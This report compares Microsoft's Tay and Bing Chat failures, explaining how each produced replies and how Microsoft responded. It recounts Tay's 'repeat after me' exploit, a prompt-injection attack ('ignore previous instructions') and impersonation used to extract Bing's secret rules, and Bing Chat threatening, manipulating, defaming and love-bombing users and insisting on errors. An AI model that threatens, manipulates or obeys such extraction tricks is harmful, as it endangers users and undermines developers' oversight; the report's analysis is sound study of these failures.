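# Microsoft's Tay and Bing Chat Failures: Repetition, Launch Pressure and a New Model

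## Tay in 2016 and how these chatbots work

Tay and Bing Chat were Microsoft chatbots, programs that converse with people in writing. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and antisemitic messages. The company apologised, promised to learn from the failure and ran a more cautious successor for several years. On 7 February 2023 it opened a preview of Bing Chat, the chat mode of its Bing search engine, which was soon insulting and threatening some of its users. To explain why a company with that experience released a second abusive chatbot, this report first describes how the two programs produced their replies, which they did in different ways.

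### How a language model produces a reply

Bing Chat ran on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Suppose a user types "Is the museum open on Monday?" The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the first word of the reply (strictly, every token, which may be a word or a piece of one). "No" might get 40 per cent, "The" 30 and "Yes" 15, with the remainder spread thinly over thousands of others. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and calculates again for the next word. It stops when it picks a marker that means the reply is over. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step:

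P(reply) = P(word 1 | text so far) × P(word 2 | text so far, word 1) × …

The "text so far" includes the whole conversation, or as much of it as the model can take in, so a reply depends on the tone of the earlier exchanges as well as on the last question. The procedure also doesn't check the museum's opening hours unless the developers attach a search engine and paste its results into the text, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat.

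A language model that has only been trained to predict internet text makes a poor assistant. Online, a question about whether a museum is open may be followed by an answer, more questions or a sarcastic remark, and the model has learned to predict all of these. Developers correct this partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with helpful answers. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare or rate the model's replies, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards replies that score well. Raters would prefer a helpful answer to a sarcastic one, so sarcastic replies become less likely, though still possible.

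A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the developer places before the conversation, for example "You are a polite guide. Answer in one sentence." Unlike fine-tuning and RLHF, it doesn't change the numbers stored inside the model. The instructions work because they are part of the text that the model continues, and a polite sentence is a likely continuation of them. Microsoft called its system prompt the metaprompt.

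### From XiaoIce to Tay

Tay came out of an older line of chatbots. In May 2014 Microsoft launched XiaoIce ("Little Ice") in China as a companion for casual talk. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018), an account from inside Microsoft, describes two ways such social chatbots find replies. Retrieval works like a web search. Developers collect pairs of messages and responses from human conversations on social networks and index them. When a user writes something, the program looks up similar messages and fetches the responses people gave to them. Generation builds the reply word by word with a neural network, much as in the museum example, though the networks of that period were far smaller than the one behind Bing Chat. With either method, a ranking program chooses among the candidate replies.

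XiaoIce relied on retrieval for its first three years. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) dates its use of neural generation to the fifth version, in August 2017, more than a year after Tay. By 2018, 70 per cent of its responses came from its own past conversations with users. The developers first removed inappropriate content, personal information and anything that didn't fit XiaoIce's persona, an affectionate 18-year-old girl. A design of this kind lets users influence the bot's future replies, so it depends heavily on the filter. The team judged XiaoIce's success by the average number of turns in a conversation, which rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the version of August 2016.

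XiaoIce was popular, and in its first two years it caused Microsoft no scandal on Tay's scale. On the day Tay launched, Fortune (2016) put XiaoIce's audience on the Chinese network Weibo at 15 million. Two days later Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research arm, gave a figure of 40 million and said this success had made the company wonder whether a similar program would captivate people in a very different culture.

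Tay tested that idea. According to its official site, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), Microsoft's Technology and Research and Bing teams developed the bot to research "conversational understanding". It was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24 and wrote like a 19-year-old American girl. It ran on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Its developers used anonymised public data and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Users were told that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and Fortune reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its language to individual people.

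### Sixteen hours on Twitter

The trouble began on the first day. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the events from tweets and message-board posts. At 11:00 a thread about Tay opened on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with a long record of pranks and harassment. For nearly six hours its users baited the bot more or less at random. They got some laughs but, in Thomas's reading, did not corrupt it. Then, at about 16:50, a Twitter user found that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions and a demonstration on 4chan.

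BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes an exchange in which a user tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay, and Tay declined to comment. The user then got the remark by using "repeat after me". Tay evidently had some protection against the subject when it composed its own replies, but the copying function bypassed it. Thomas noticed a similar protection, a stock response on Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video-game world. Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay also had filters for vulgarity. Tay had a picture game in which it circled a face in a photograph and captioned it, and users exploited this by sending it Hitler's face.

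Word of Tay spread on 4chan and a similar forum, 8chan. A later retrospective in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, describes a 4chan post that linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Over the day, Tay denied the Holocaust and tweeted that Hitler was right and that Jews were behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. DW's *A racist machine* quotes it as saying that "feminism is cancer". Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* reports that Tay also used racial slurs and openly called for genocide. Other tweets attacked named individuals.

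Microsoft deleted some of the worst messages and took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch. By then the account had sent more than 96,000 tweets. The company's explanation changed over the following days. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that Microsoft first said the inappropriate replies happened as the program learned and reflected how some people were talking to it. In a further statement, the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

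On 30 March, a week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then fell into a loop and tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Because each of these tweets mentioned Tay's own username, they filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay down again, made the account private and never brought it back.

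### What Tay repeated and what it produced

A reporter for The Verge, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces, searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat. The popular account, that Twitter taught Tay to be racist, therefore doesn't explain much of the worst material. A "repeat after me" tweet is evidence about the person who typed it and the developers who left the function open to strangers, but it shows almost nothing about what the rest of the program had learned.

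Some of the abuse had no such origin. In The Verge's example, a user in an otherwise dull conversation asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas thought the tweet was typical of a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text, with the wrong things put into a correct sentence pattern. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay for failing to choose between Katy Perry's music and Taylor Swift's, Tay replied with a sentence that accused Swift of rape. When another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up.

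Users also led Tay into some replies without dictating them. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025) records that after a user remarked that Jews had probably carried out the September 11 attacks, Tay asserted it as a fact. It is hard to establish how many of the 96,000 tweets were dictated, how many were prompted and how many Tay composed itself, because Microsoft deleted many of them. Thomas also points out that the pictures in the press often came from the trolls themselves, who could leave out the message Tay was replying to.

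It is even less certain whether Tay learned its abuse from users during the day. BuzzFeed News said that Tay took in hate speech until it "began to regurgitate" it "on her own". Thomas at first wrote that dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and become reusable. He withdrew the claim later that day, after searching for dictated text in later tweets and finding none. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, accepted that Tay reused what people wrote to it but thought the word "learning" overstated it. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), he described "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words" by a system that did not understand what it was saying.

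Microsoft never published a technical description detailed enough to settle how Tay worked, so outsiders have relied on inference. Thomas thought "repeat after me" was too much like a command to have come from a conversational system, and guessed that it was a fixed rule left over from development. He later traced the rule to ALICE, a 1990s chatbot whose hand-written scripts are free for anyone to reuse, or to a similar set of scripts. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, endorsed his finding. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay at an early stage, called it a search engine with no AI. That would fit the retrieval design of XiaoIce, and press reports at the time described Tay as similar to XiaoIce or based on it, but nobody has verified who the commenter was.

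The evidence best supports the view that a copying function produced many of Tay's worst tweets, and that Tay could also compose offensive sentences without it. Microsoft advertised that Tay could learn from users, and Tay may have done so, but no outsider has shown that such learning made the bot racist in an afternoon.

### The apology and the charge that Microsoft should have known

Lee issued the formal apology on Friday 25 March in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", words that Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, and many other reporters repeated. Lee then defended the preparation, writing that the team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions.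 Once the team was comfortable with the results, he explained, it wanted many more people to talk to Tay, and Twitter was the logical place to find them.

Lee said that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he said, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. He did not name the vulnerability, and Thomas objected to this because a leftover command that anyone could find by typing three words would point to poor quality control, a more ordinary failing than a gap in the defences against a clever attack.

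Lee promised that Microsoft would repair the vulnerability, do everything possible to limit technical exploits, and bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. He cautioned that no company can predict every misuse of such a system without learning from mistakes. He said developers have to test their systems on many people, often in public, and should do so with great caution and without offending anyone. These aims are hard to combine, because a public trial may teach developers something new by offending people. All of Lee's promises concern users who set out to misuse the system.

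In the fullest published reply, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), the computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argue that this kind of outcome was foreseeable, even if nobody foresaw the particular trick. Their argument is about what they call learning software, meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. When ordinary software goes wrong, someone can trace the fault to a piece of code, because the code is fixed on the day of release. Learning software keeps changing after release, so its developers cannot be confident of how it will behave. They should therefore expect surprises and guard against them before release. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky had published a similar warning in 2008, and they adapt a legal maxim to the case: "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

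They therefore want such a program to learn first in a controlled environment, with volunteers, and want something like the review boards that vet university research on human subjects to examine the plan. They also want developers to be open about what they do not know, and to allow more testing and longer lead times than for other software. They criticise how Microsoft handled the launch, too. They call taking Tay down "reactive, not proactive", and find it unclear whether Microsoft acted because of the tweets or because of the outcry. They consider human monitoring over the first 24 hours the minimum, and believe that, done properly, it would have kept every offensive tweet from the public.

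That last claim sets a high standard. At 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, Tay was posting about 100 a minute, too many for a small team to read before they appeared. Microsoft could have monitored Tay that way only by releasing it to far fewer people, which amounts to the controlled start the authors call for. The main argument also has a problem. A rule that developers should expect the unexpected would count against almost any public release of a learning system, so it does not help much in deciding which ones to allow.

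These objections do not refute the charge that the developers should have foreseen the failure, and the doubts about Tay's learning strengthen it. If the copying function was a fixed rule, as Thomas suspected, the fault did not depend on an unpredictable learning process, and a tester could have found it by typing a slur after "repeat after me". Simpler safeguards were also familiar at the time. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar said in the week of the launch that Tay should have had a filter from the start to refuse words such as "Holocaust" or "genocide". Hammond listed others, including a ban on public statements based on newly learned material, but he doubted that any would fix a program that could not tell when people were toying with it.

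Microsoft does not seem to have answered the three ethicists directly. The closest thing to a reply is Lee's apology, in which he said that the company had tested for abuse but missed one form of it, and that it could not have learned everything in private. Later remarks from the company were more contrite. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said Tay had greatly influenced Microsoft's approach to AI and taught the company the importance of accountability. In 2018 Shum and colleagues wrote that designers must develop fail-safe mechanisms for chatbots and evaluate their features thoroughly.

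By then the company had a new English-language chatbot, Zo, which it released in December 2016, at first on Kik, where conversations were mostly private. Zo had much heavier filters than Tay and avoided politics and religion when a user raised them, often regardless of what the user had said. Even so, a BuzzFeed News reporter got it to call the Quran very violent. Zo never caused a scandal on the scale of Tay's. Its longest conversation on record ran to 2,791 turns over almost 24 hours. Microsoft retired it in 2019.

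## What Bing Chat said in February 2023 and how Microsoft limited it

Microsoft released Bing Chat more gradually than Tay, which it had opened to everyone at once. From 7 February 2023 anyone could try sample queries on the Bing website, but they had to join a waiting list to have their own conversation. In its announcement, Microsoft (2023) said it would extend the preview to millions of people in the coming weeks and needed their feedback to improve its models. At first it set no limit on the length of a conversation, but it introduced one on 17 February because testers had published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them or declared its love.

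### From the leaked rules to the threats

By 9 February, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, had made Bing Chat print its system prompt. According to The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*, he told the program to ignore its previous instructions and then asked about the text that came before. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model cannot reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's.

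Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, obtained much the same document by posing as a developer at OpenAI, the company that supplied the model. The programmer Simon Willison reprinted it in *Bing: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first"* (2023). In the rules, the model was named Sydney. It was to keep that name secret and give replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". According to the document, the rules were confidential and permanent. The safety section covered users who ask for something harmful or invent a pretext for it, but no rule covered what the model should do when a user disagreed with it. Caitlin Roulston, a director of communications at Microsoft, confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine. She said that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat project and that the company was phasing out the name.

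On 12 February a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing Chat where the new Avatar film was showing. It replied that the film would come out on 16 December 2022, two months in the past. Asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing Chat said that the year was 2022 and that the user would have to wait ten months for the film. It suggested that a virus might be making the user's phone show the wrong date. By the end it had called the user unreasonable and stubborn, and it offered a button with a ready-made apology for the user to click.

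Two days later von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that Bing Chat searched the web, found his posts about the leaked rules and described him as a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Willison quotes a differently worded reply, so von Hagen seems to have asked more than once. In that reply, Bing Chat told him that "my rules are more important than not harming you" and threatened to report him to the authorities if he hacked it again.

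That evening Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked with Bing Chat for two hours. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) described the conversation two days later, and the newspaper published the full transcript. Roose asked about the chatbot's rules and then about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide and repress. Bing Chat answered that such a self would be tired of its rules and would want to be free, powerful and alive. After about an hour it said that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. When Roose replied that he was happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner with his wife, Bing Chat told him the dinner had been boring.

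On 15 February, Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, asked Bing Chat about mistakes that the agency had covered. O'Brien writes in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that it denied the mistakes, accused him of lying and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods about it. When he pressed it to explain itself, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, insulted his face and teeth, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s.

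Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording from the same period in which Bing Chat writes "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", adds that it can expose and ruin him, and then deletes the messages. O'Brien and Roose also saw replies disappear. Bing Chat erased a toxic answer to O'Brien within seconds and offered a fun fact about a breakfast cereal mascot. Microsoft evidently had a filter that checked replies as they appeared on the screen, so users could read some of the worst ones before it removed them. The filter was also inconsistent, removing a list of destructive acts that Roose had asked for but leaving a similar list in place when he asked again and called the question hypothetical.

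Some of these accounts are better documented than others. Roose published his entire conversation, Lazar recorded his, and O'Brien reported his own. The Avatar exchange rests on screenshots from an anonymous user, and Willison first thought it looked like a prank. He decided it was probably real because it resembled many other examples, including some from writers he trusted, and because the user's Reddit history showed no sign of a hoaxer.

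### Four kinds of reply

The published replies fall into four kinds, and many belong to more than one. Hostility was the easiest to recognise. Bing Chat told O'Brien that he was "one of the most evil and worst people in history". It called another journalist a liar and a fraud, according to Futurism. Some of these replies were also defamatory, since the chatbot made false statements about named people through a search engine that users consult for facts.

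Other replies were manipulative, meaning that they worked on a person's guilt, fear or affection to push them towards a belief or an action without giving them a good reason for it. This definition concerns the effect on the user and leaves open whether the model intended anything. One example is "You're married, but you don't love your spouse". Roose told the chatbot during the conversation that it seemed to be love-bombing him, and he had trouble sleeping that night. The demand for an apology in the Avatar exchange was also manipulative, because it put pressure on someone to admit to a mistake that the chatbot had made. Looking back in *Notes from Bing Chat*, Willison (2024) called the episode "our first encounter with manipulative AI".

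Bing Chat often made factual errors, which Microsoft had warned about. It made up figures even in the company's launch demonstration. In a summary comparing two clothing companies, it gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65 instead of $2.00. A user who notices such a mistake can correct it, but in the Avatar exchange Bing Chat showed a separate fault by becoming more insistent when corrected: "Please trust me, I'm Bing, and I know the date."

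The last kind consists of claims about the chatbot's own feelings or secret actions. Another Reddit user asked Bing Chat whether it remembered their previous conversation. It said that it did, but produced an empty box. When the user asked how it felt about forgetting, it replied that it felt "sad and scared". Those words were in a Fortune headline by 14 February (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*). Bing Chat also told a journalist at The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams, for which there was no evidence. It gave Roose the names of three developers it said it was friendly with, and told him stories about their hobbies and office pranks. When he said he couldn't find them on the companies' websites, it said they used false names with it.

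### Whether the threats showed what a model would do

Commentators in 2023 disagreed about whether there was any reason for fear when Bing Chat wrote "I can ruin you". The same words from a person would give the recipient some reason to fear what that person would do next.

Connor Leahy, the chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that "Sydney is a warning shot". He did not think that Bing Chat could do much harm itself, but he was concerned that a program with internet access was threatening its users, against its developers' wishes and for reasons the developers did not understand, while competing companies were working to make such programs more capable. He expected later systems to be better at planning and at manipulating people. In his view, training a model on human ratings only puts a smiling mask on it, which an unexpected prompt can remove. Von Hagen also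 did not feel in danger from Bing Chat, but he was "scared in the long term".

The sceptics pointed to how a language model works. Willison wrote that in the memory conversation the program was predicting the next piece of text, after absorbing too much bad science fiction, and was not having an existential crisis. An essay in the AI Incident Database compared Roose's conversation to improvisational theatre, in which an actor accepts whatever premise a partner introduces and builds on it. Roose himself pointed out that Bing Chat could write about hacking and spreading propaganda but had no means of doing either.

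Von Hagen's exchange gives the sceptics some support. Bing Chat told him that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first or asked for harmful content. "In that case", it said, it would add a disclaimer, summarise search results or carry out a harmless version of the task. Within two sentences, an apparent threat of revenge had become an almost word-for-word restatement of the safety rules in its system prompt. O'Brien's experience also supports the sceptics. The day after the insults, the Associated Press asked Bing Chat for comment. It said that it did not recall comparing anyone to Hitler and apologised in case it had. It kept no memory between sessions, so it could not have carried a grudge from one to the next.

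Wherever Bing Chat's words came from, they could have effects. Microsoft's software already ran the search queries it wrote, and some testers were asking for a version that could send email. If Microsoft had connected the model to an email account, it could have sent a real person a threatening message that fitted the drama of the conversation, whatever it wanted. The published replies are poor evidence that Bing Chat had a lasting wish to harm anyone, but better evidence that it would write threats again in similar conversations. Leahy's worry depends only on that tendency and a more capable system.

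The chatbot's words could cause some harm even if nobody acted on them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told the Associated Press that the chatbot could defame people, deeply disturb users and suggest hurting others.

### How far users provoked it

Many of the people who published these conversations had been trying to see what the chatbot would do. Tangermann mentioned provocation in the headline of *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*. Von Hagen had tricked the program into revealing its rules. In the exchange that Willison quotes, von Hagen also asked whether protecting those rules mattered more to it than not harming him, and Bing Chat chose the rules. His question had introduced both the idea of harm and the choice between harm and the rules.

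Roose conceded that he had pushed Bing Chat "out of its comfort zone". Early in the transcript, he asked which of its rules it would like to change, and it said none. He asked what ability it wished for, and it said seeing images and videos. He raised the shadow self in his fifteenth message. Bing Chat first summarised Jung and said that it was "just a chat mode". Pirate Wires, which was unimpressed by Roose's column, thought this reply had put him in his place. Bing Chat then added that its shadow self might be the part that wanted to see images or change its rules. Roose took up both suggestions and asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible". It answered with the speech about wanting to be alive, which included images, videos and new rules. Bing Chat was developing material that his questions had introduced. When it later asked him several times to drop the subject, he appealed to it as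 a friend to continue.

The user's provocation explains the dark fantasies in this conversation well, but it explains much less well why Bing Chat declared its love and continued when he asked it to stop. The declaration came in reply to his forty-fourth message. Shortly before, Bing Chat had asked whether he trusted and liked it, he had said yes, and it had offered to tell him a secret. He had been warm towards it but had not mentioned love. Afterwards he tried five times to change the subject: to Bing's new responsibilities, anything less uncomfortable, films, programming languages and buying a rake. The first four times, Bing Chat returned to love within the same reply. The fifth time, it gave him a normal answer about rakes and returned to love a moment later.

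O'Brien's case lies somewhere in between. *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired* (Allyn, 2023) reported that the bot became belligerent only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should pull the plug on it because of its inaccurate answers. The question was pointed, but a reporter testing a search engine might reasonably ask it. The Associated Press also found that Bing Chat became defensive after a handful of questions about its past mistakes.

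Other conversations began with an ordinary request. Curious_Evolver wanted to see a film, and argued with the chatbot only to say that the year was 2023. The messages from this user that Willison quotes remain polite and include assurances of good intentions. The person who asked about memory wanted to know what the product could do, and described the result as an accident. Neither user had told the chatbot what to say, tried to trick it or asked it to imagine anything.

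These two cases show that Bing Chat could go wrong without being provoked. They also suggest that its failures were milder in ordinary conversations, which led to rebukes and displays of distress. Threats to harm someone appear mainly in conversations where the user was testing the chatbot or questioning its conduct. Lazar's conversation is hard to classify because TIME does not report what he typed before the threats.

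### Microsoft's explanation and its figures

Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, on the evening of 15 February. It said that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" Bing Chat could become repetitive, or users could prompt or provoke it into replies that did not match the tone its designers wanted. According to Microsoft, long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected users' tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won’t run into it". Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, but that the length and range of their conversation might have contributed.

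Microsoft's explanation partly fits the published cases. Roose's conversation was very long, and the chatbot did take up his intimate tone. But the threshold of 15 questions is too high. In Willison's abridged version of the Avatar exchange, Bing Chat replies to the user's eighth message by accusing the user of wasting its time. In the memory conversation, it wrote that it felt "sad and scared" within four messages. Its threatening reply to von Hagen opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting the leaked rules reserved for the start of a conversation, so it was probably the first thing the chatbot wrote to him in that session.

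The idea that the model copied the user's tone does not easily explain the Avatar exchange, where the user stayed polite and the chatbot did not. Narayanan called it "disingenuous" to suggest that the failures were a matter of tone when the chatbot was making false accusations against people.

Microsoft never published a count of such replies, so it is hard to say how often they occurred. In the first week, testers in more than 169 countries tried the preview, and 71 per cent of the ratings they gave its AI-powered answers were thumbs-up. That percentage covers search answers of every sort and does not show how many conversations turned hostile. Later in the month Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that the bad cases were "literally a handful" among testers who by then numbered a million (*Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, 2023).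 After a month, Mehdi reported in *The New Bing and Edge* that there had been more than 45 million chats, at roughly three per session, though Microsoft had capped the length of sessions for most of that month.

Microsoft found that about 1 per cent of chat conversations ran to 50 messages or more. If a message means either a question or a reply, each of these conversations contained about 25 questions or more, well beyond the point at which the company said trouble could begin. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many of them went wrong. The number can't be estimated from examples in the press, because people post their strangest conversations and leave out the dull ones, while others who received abuse may never have posted it. Hostile replies were probably a small share of all use, but more numerous than the handful Mehdi described.

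Mehdi also told NPR that Microsoft "didn't quite predict" that people would use the chatbot in this way, because it had not held hours-long conversations about personal matters during development. He did not regret the release and said a company could find only so much in a laboratory. Scott had similarly told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This argument has some force for Roose's two-hour conversation, but it is weaker for the conversations that went wrong within a few messages. A small group of testers could have found those problems by contradicting the chatbot about a date or asking it what it remembered.

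### The caps, the new instructions and the protests

On 17 February, the day after Roose's column appeared, Microsoft limited conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in its second post headed *The new Bing & Edge* that the vast majority of users found what they were looking for within five turns. After the fifth, Bing Chat asked the user to start a new topic and cleared the earlier exchanges. This prevented a quarrel or flirtation from escalating over a long conversation, but Bing Chat could still give a bad reply in the first few turns.

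Microsoft also changed the system prompt to instruct the model to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user, and to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. The chatbot now closed the conversation when users asked about its feelings. It answered many questions by saying that it preferred not to continue, that it was still learning and that it was grateful for the user's patience, followed by a praying hands emoji. The instruction about disagreement partly filled the gap in the leaked rules. A chatbot that followed it would not have demanded an apology from Curious_Evolver, but it could still have been wrong about the year, and would have ended the conversation without saying where the film was showing.

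Ars Technica's *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy* (2023) reported on 17 February that Microsoft's changes had already sharply reduced the threats, existential meltdowns and declarations of love. Some users complained that the product had become useless, and a few believed that Microsoft had silenced a sentient being. Others objected because five turns are too few for a piece of writing or a search that needs several refinements.

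Microsoft relaxed the limits gradually. On 21 February, in a post that TipRanks quotes, it said that many users wanted longer chats back and raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. The company now described the original problem as "a handful of cases" in which long sessions had confused the model. It soon added three settings, Precise, Balanced and Creative, that let users choose how freely the chatbot wrote. By 8 March the limits were 10 turns per session and 120 per day, according to Digital Trends (2023). On 1 June, Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported a limit of 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day.

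By June the cap was thirty turns, twice the length at which Microsoft had said in February that the trouble began. If that explanation was right, the cap could no longer have been the main protection, and Microsoft must have been relying on the new instructions, its filters or changes to the model. Those measures did not always work, since users got similar output from the renamed product in early 2024.

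## Whether Bing Chat repeated Tay's failure

In February 2023 the news site Semafor compared Bing Chat to Tay and found it bewildering that Microsoft had missed the new chatbot's more obvious flaws. Both times, Microsoft had released an abusive chatbot to the public, but the failures differed in other respects. Whether the second repeated the first depends on which similarities and differences matter.

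### What counts as a repetition

Two chatbots produce the same kind of output if a single content rule would forbid what both wrote. Their failures have the same technical cause if a single software repair would have prevented both. The organisation made the same lapse if a single change in how it prepares and releases products would have prevented both. An organisation can repeat a lapse without repeating a technical fault. For example, a car maker that twice skips its cold-weather tests may sell one model with brakes that freeze and another with a battery that dies.

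A repeated failure is a harmful result that an organisation has had before, even if the technical cause is different. Software engineers use "regression" more narrowly, for the return of a fault they had already fixed, often because a later change undid the fix.

Bing Chat's behaviour was not a regression from Tay's, because Microsoft withdrew Tay and never released a repaired version. In its 2016 apology, Microsoft said it was "hard at work addressing the specific vulnerability", but Tay reappeared only once, by accident, and misbehaved again. Even a successful repair would probably not have carried over to Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model and shared no known code with Tay.

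### The argument premise by premise

The argument for repetition is that Microsoft knew a public chatbot could turn abusive and had promised to anticipate this, but then released another chatbot that turned abusive.

Tay alone establishes that Microsoft knew chatbots could misbehave. Semafor adds that similar incidents at other companies had made rogue chatbots familiar by 2023, though its most recent example, a Meta program that made up a study on the benefits of eating crushed glass, involved inaccuracy, not abuse. It excused executives for missing a few forum posts, but thought they should have known that chatbots tend to misbehave, especially when users provoke them. Microsoft's knowledge was general, however. It had learned from Tay that some users will try to make a chatbot say terrible things, but not that a chatbot might become hostile to someone who wanted to see a film.

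The promise was also too narrow to support the argument, because Microsoft had committed itself to caution but not to preventing the particular things that Bing Chat did. Peter Lee's apology made Tay's return conditional on anticipating "malicious intent". That condition covered only Tay and people who meant harm, and the user who asked Bing Chat about the Avatar film meant none. Lee also called for "great caution" in public trials, a broader standard by which the waiting list for Bing Chat counts in Microsoft's favour and the lack of any limit on the length of conversations counts against it.

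Nobody disputes that Bing Chat turned abusive. A spokesperson stressed to Semafor that Microsoft was still testing it and collecting feedback, but Tay was also an experiment, and a threat from a preview is just as unpleasant as one from a finished product.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the lesson of Tay, properly applied, would have helped with Bing Chat, because a company can suffer two similar embarrassments without making the same mistake twice. Microsoft's position was that it had applied the lesson. "Past learnings have helped shape our approach to responsible AI", the spokesperson said, and pointed to the company's AI principles. In 2022 its Office of Responsible AI had published 27 pages on how to put those principles into practice. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the new technology's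 potential harms before the release and had built tools to measure and reduce them.

### Where the two failures differed

| | Tay (2016) | Bing Chat (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly deliberate baiting, often with "repeat after me"; some ordinary messages | Probing by testers, questions about its errors, some ordinary requests |
| Learning | Advertised as learning from users; no proof that this caused the abuse | No memory between sessions; replies depended on the conversation so far |
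| Content | Slurs, Holocaust denial, attacks on named people | Insults, threats, false accusations, declarations of love |
| Audience | Anyone on Twitter | One user at a time, until that user published the conversation |
| Exposure | About 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets | Ten days without a limit on conversation length |
| Remedy | Withdrawal | Limits on length and new instructions, with the service still running |

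These differences give Microsoft a serious defence, which is that it had dealt with the problem it knew about and then met a new one. Outsiders turned Tay into a source of slurs, in many cases by dictating them. Bing Chat filtered slurs fairly well, although Futurism reported a case in which it prompted a user to say "Heil Hitler". The harmful messages that got past its filters were mostly threats and emotional pressure aimed at the user. A list of forbidden words would have stopped much of what Tay posted, but it would not have stopped Bing Chat from telling a married man that he did not love his wife.

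Tay's output was also less consistent than Bing Chat's. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reproduces a tweet in which Tay wrote "i love feminism now", although Tay also called feminism a cancer. A program that copies and recombines what strangers type is likely to contradict itself like this. Bing Chat's hostile replies to different people were similar enough that users soon spoke of Sydney as a character.

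The defence succeeds on the technical cause. Deleting Tay's "repeat after me" function would have taught a developer nothing about how to stop Bing Chat from threatening people. Microsoft's two explanations sound alike because the company partly blamed the way people were talking to the chatbot, both in 2016 and in *The new Bing & Edge*, but the programs both echoed their users only in that loose sense. The defence also mostly succeeds on output, because the two sets of replies have little in common beyond being abusive.

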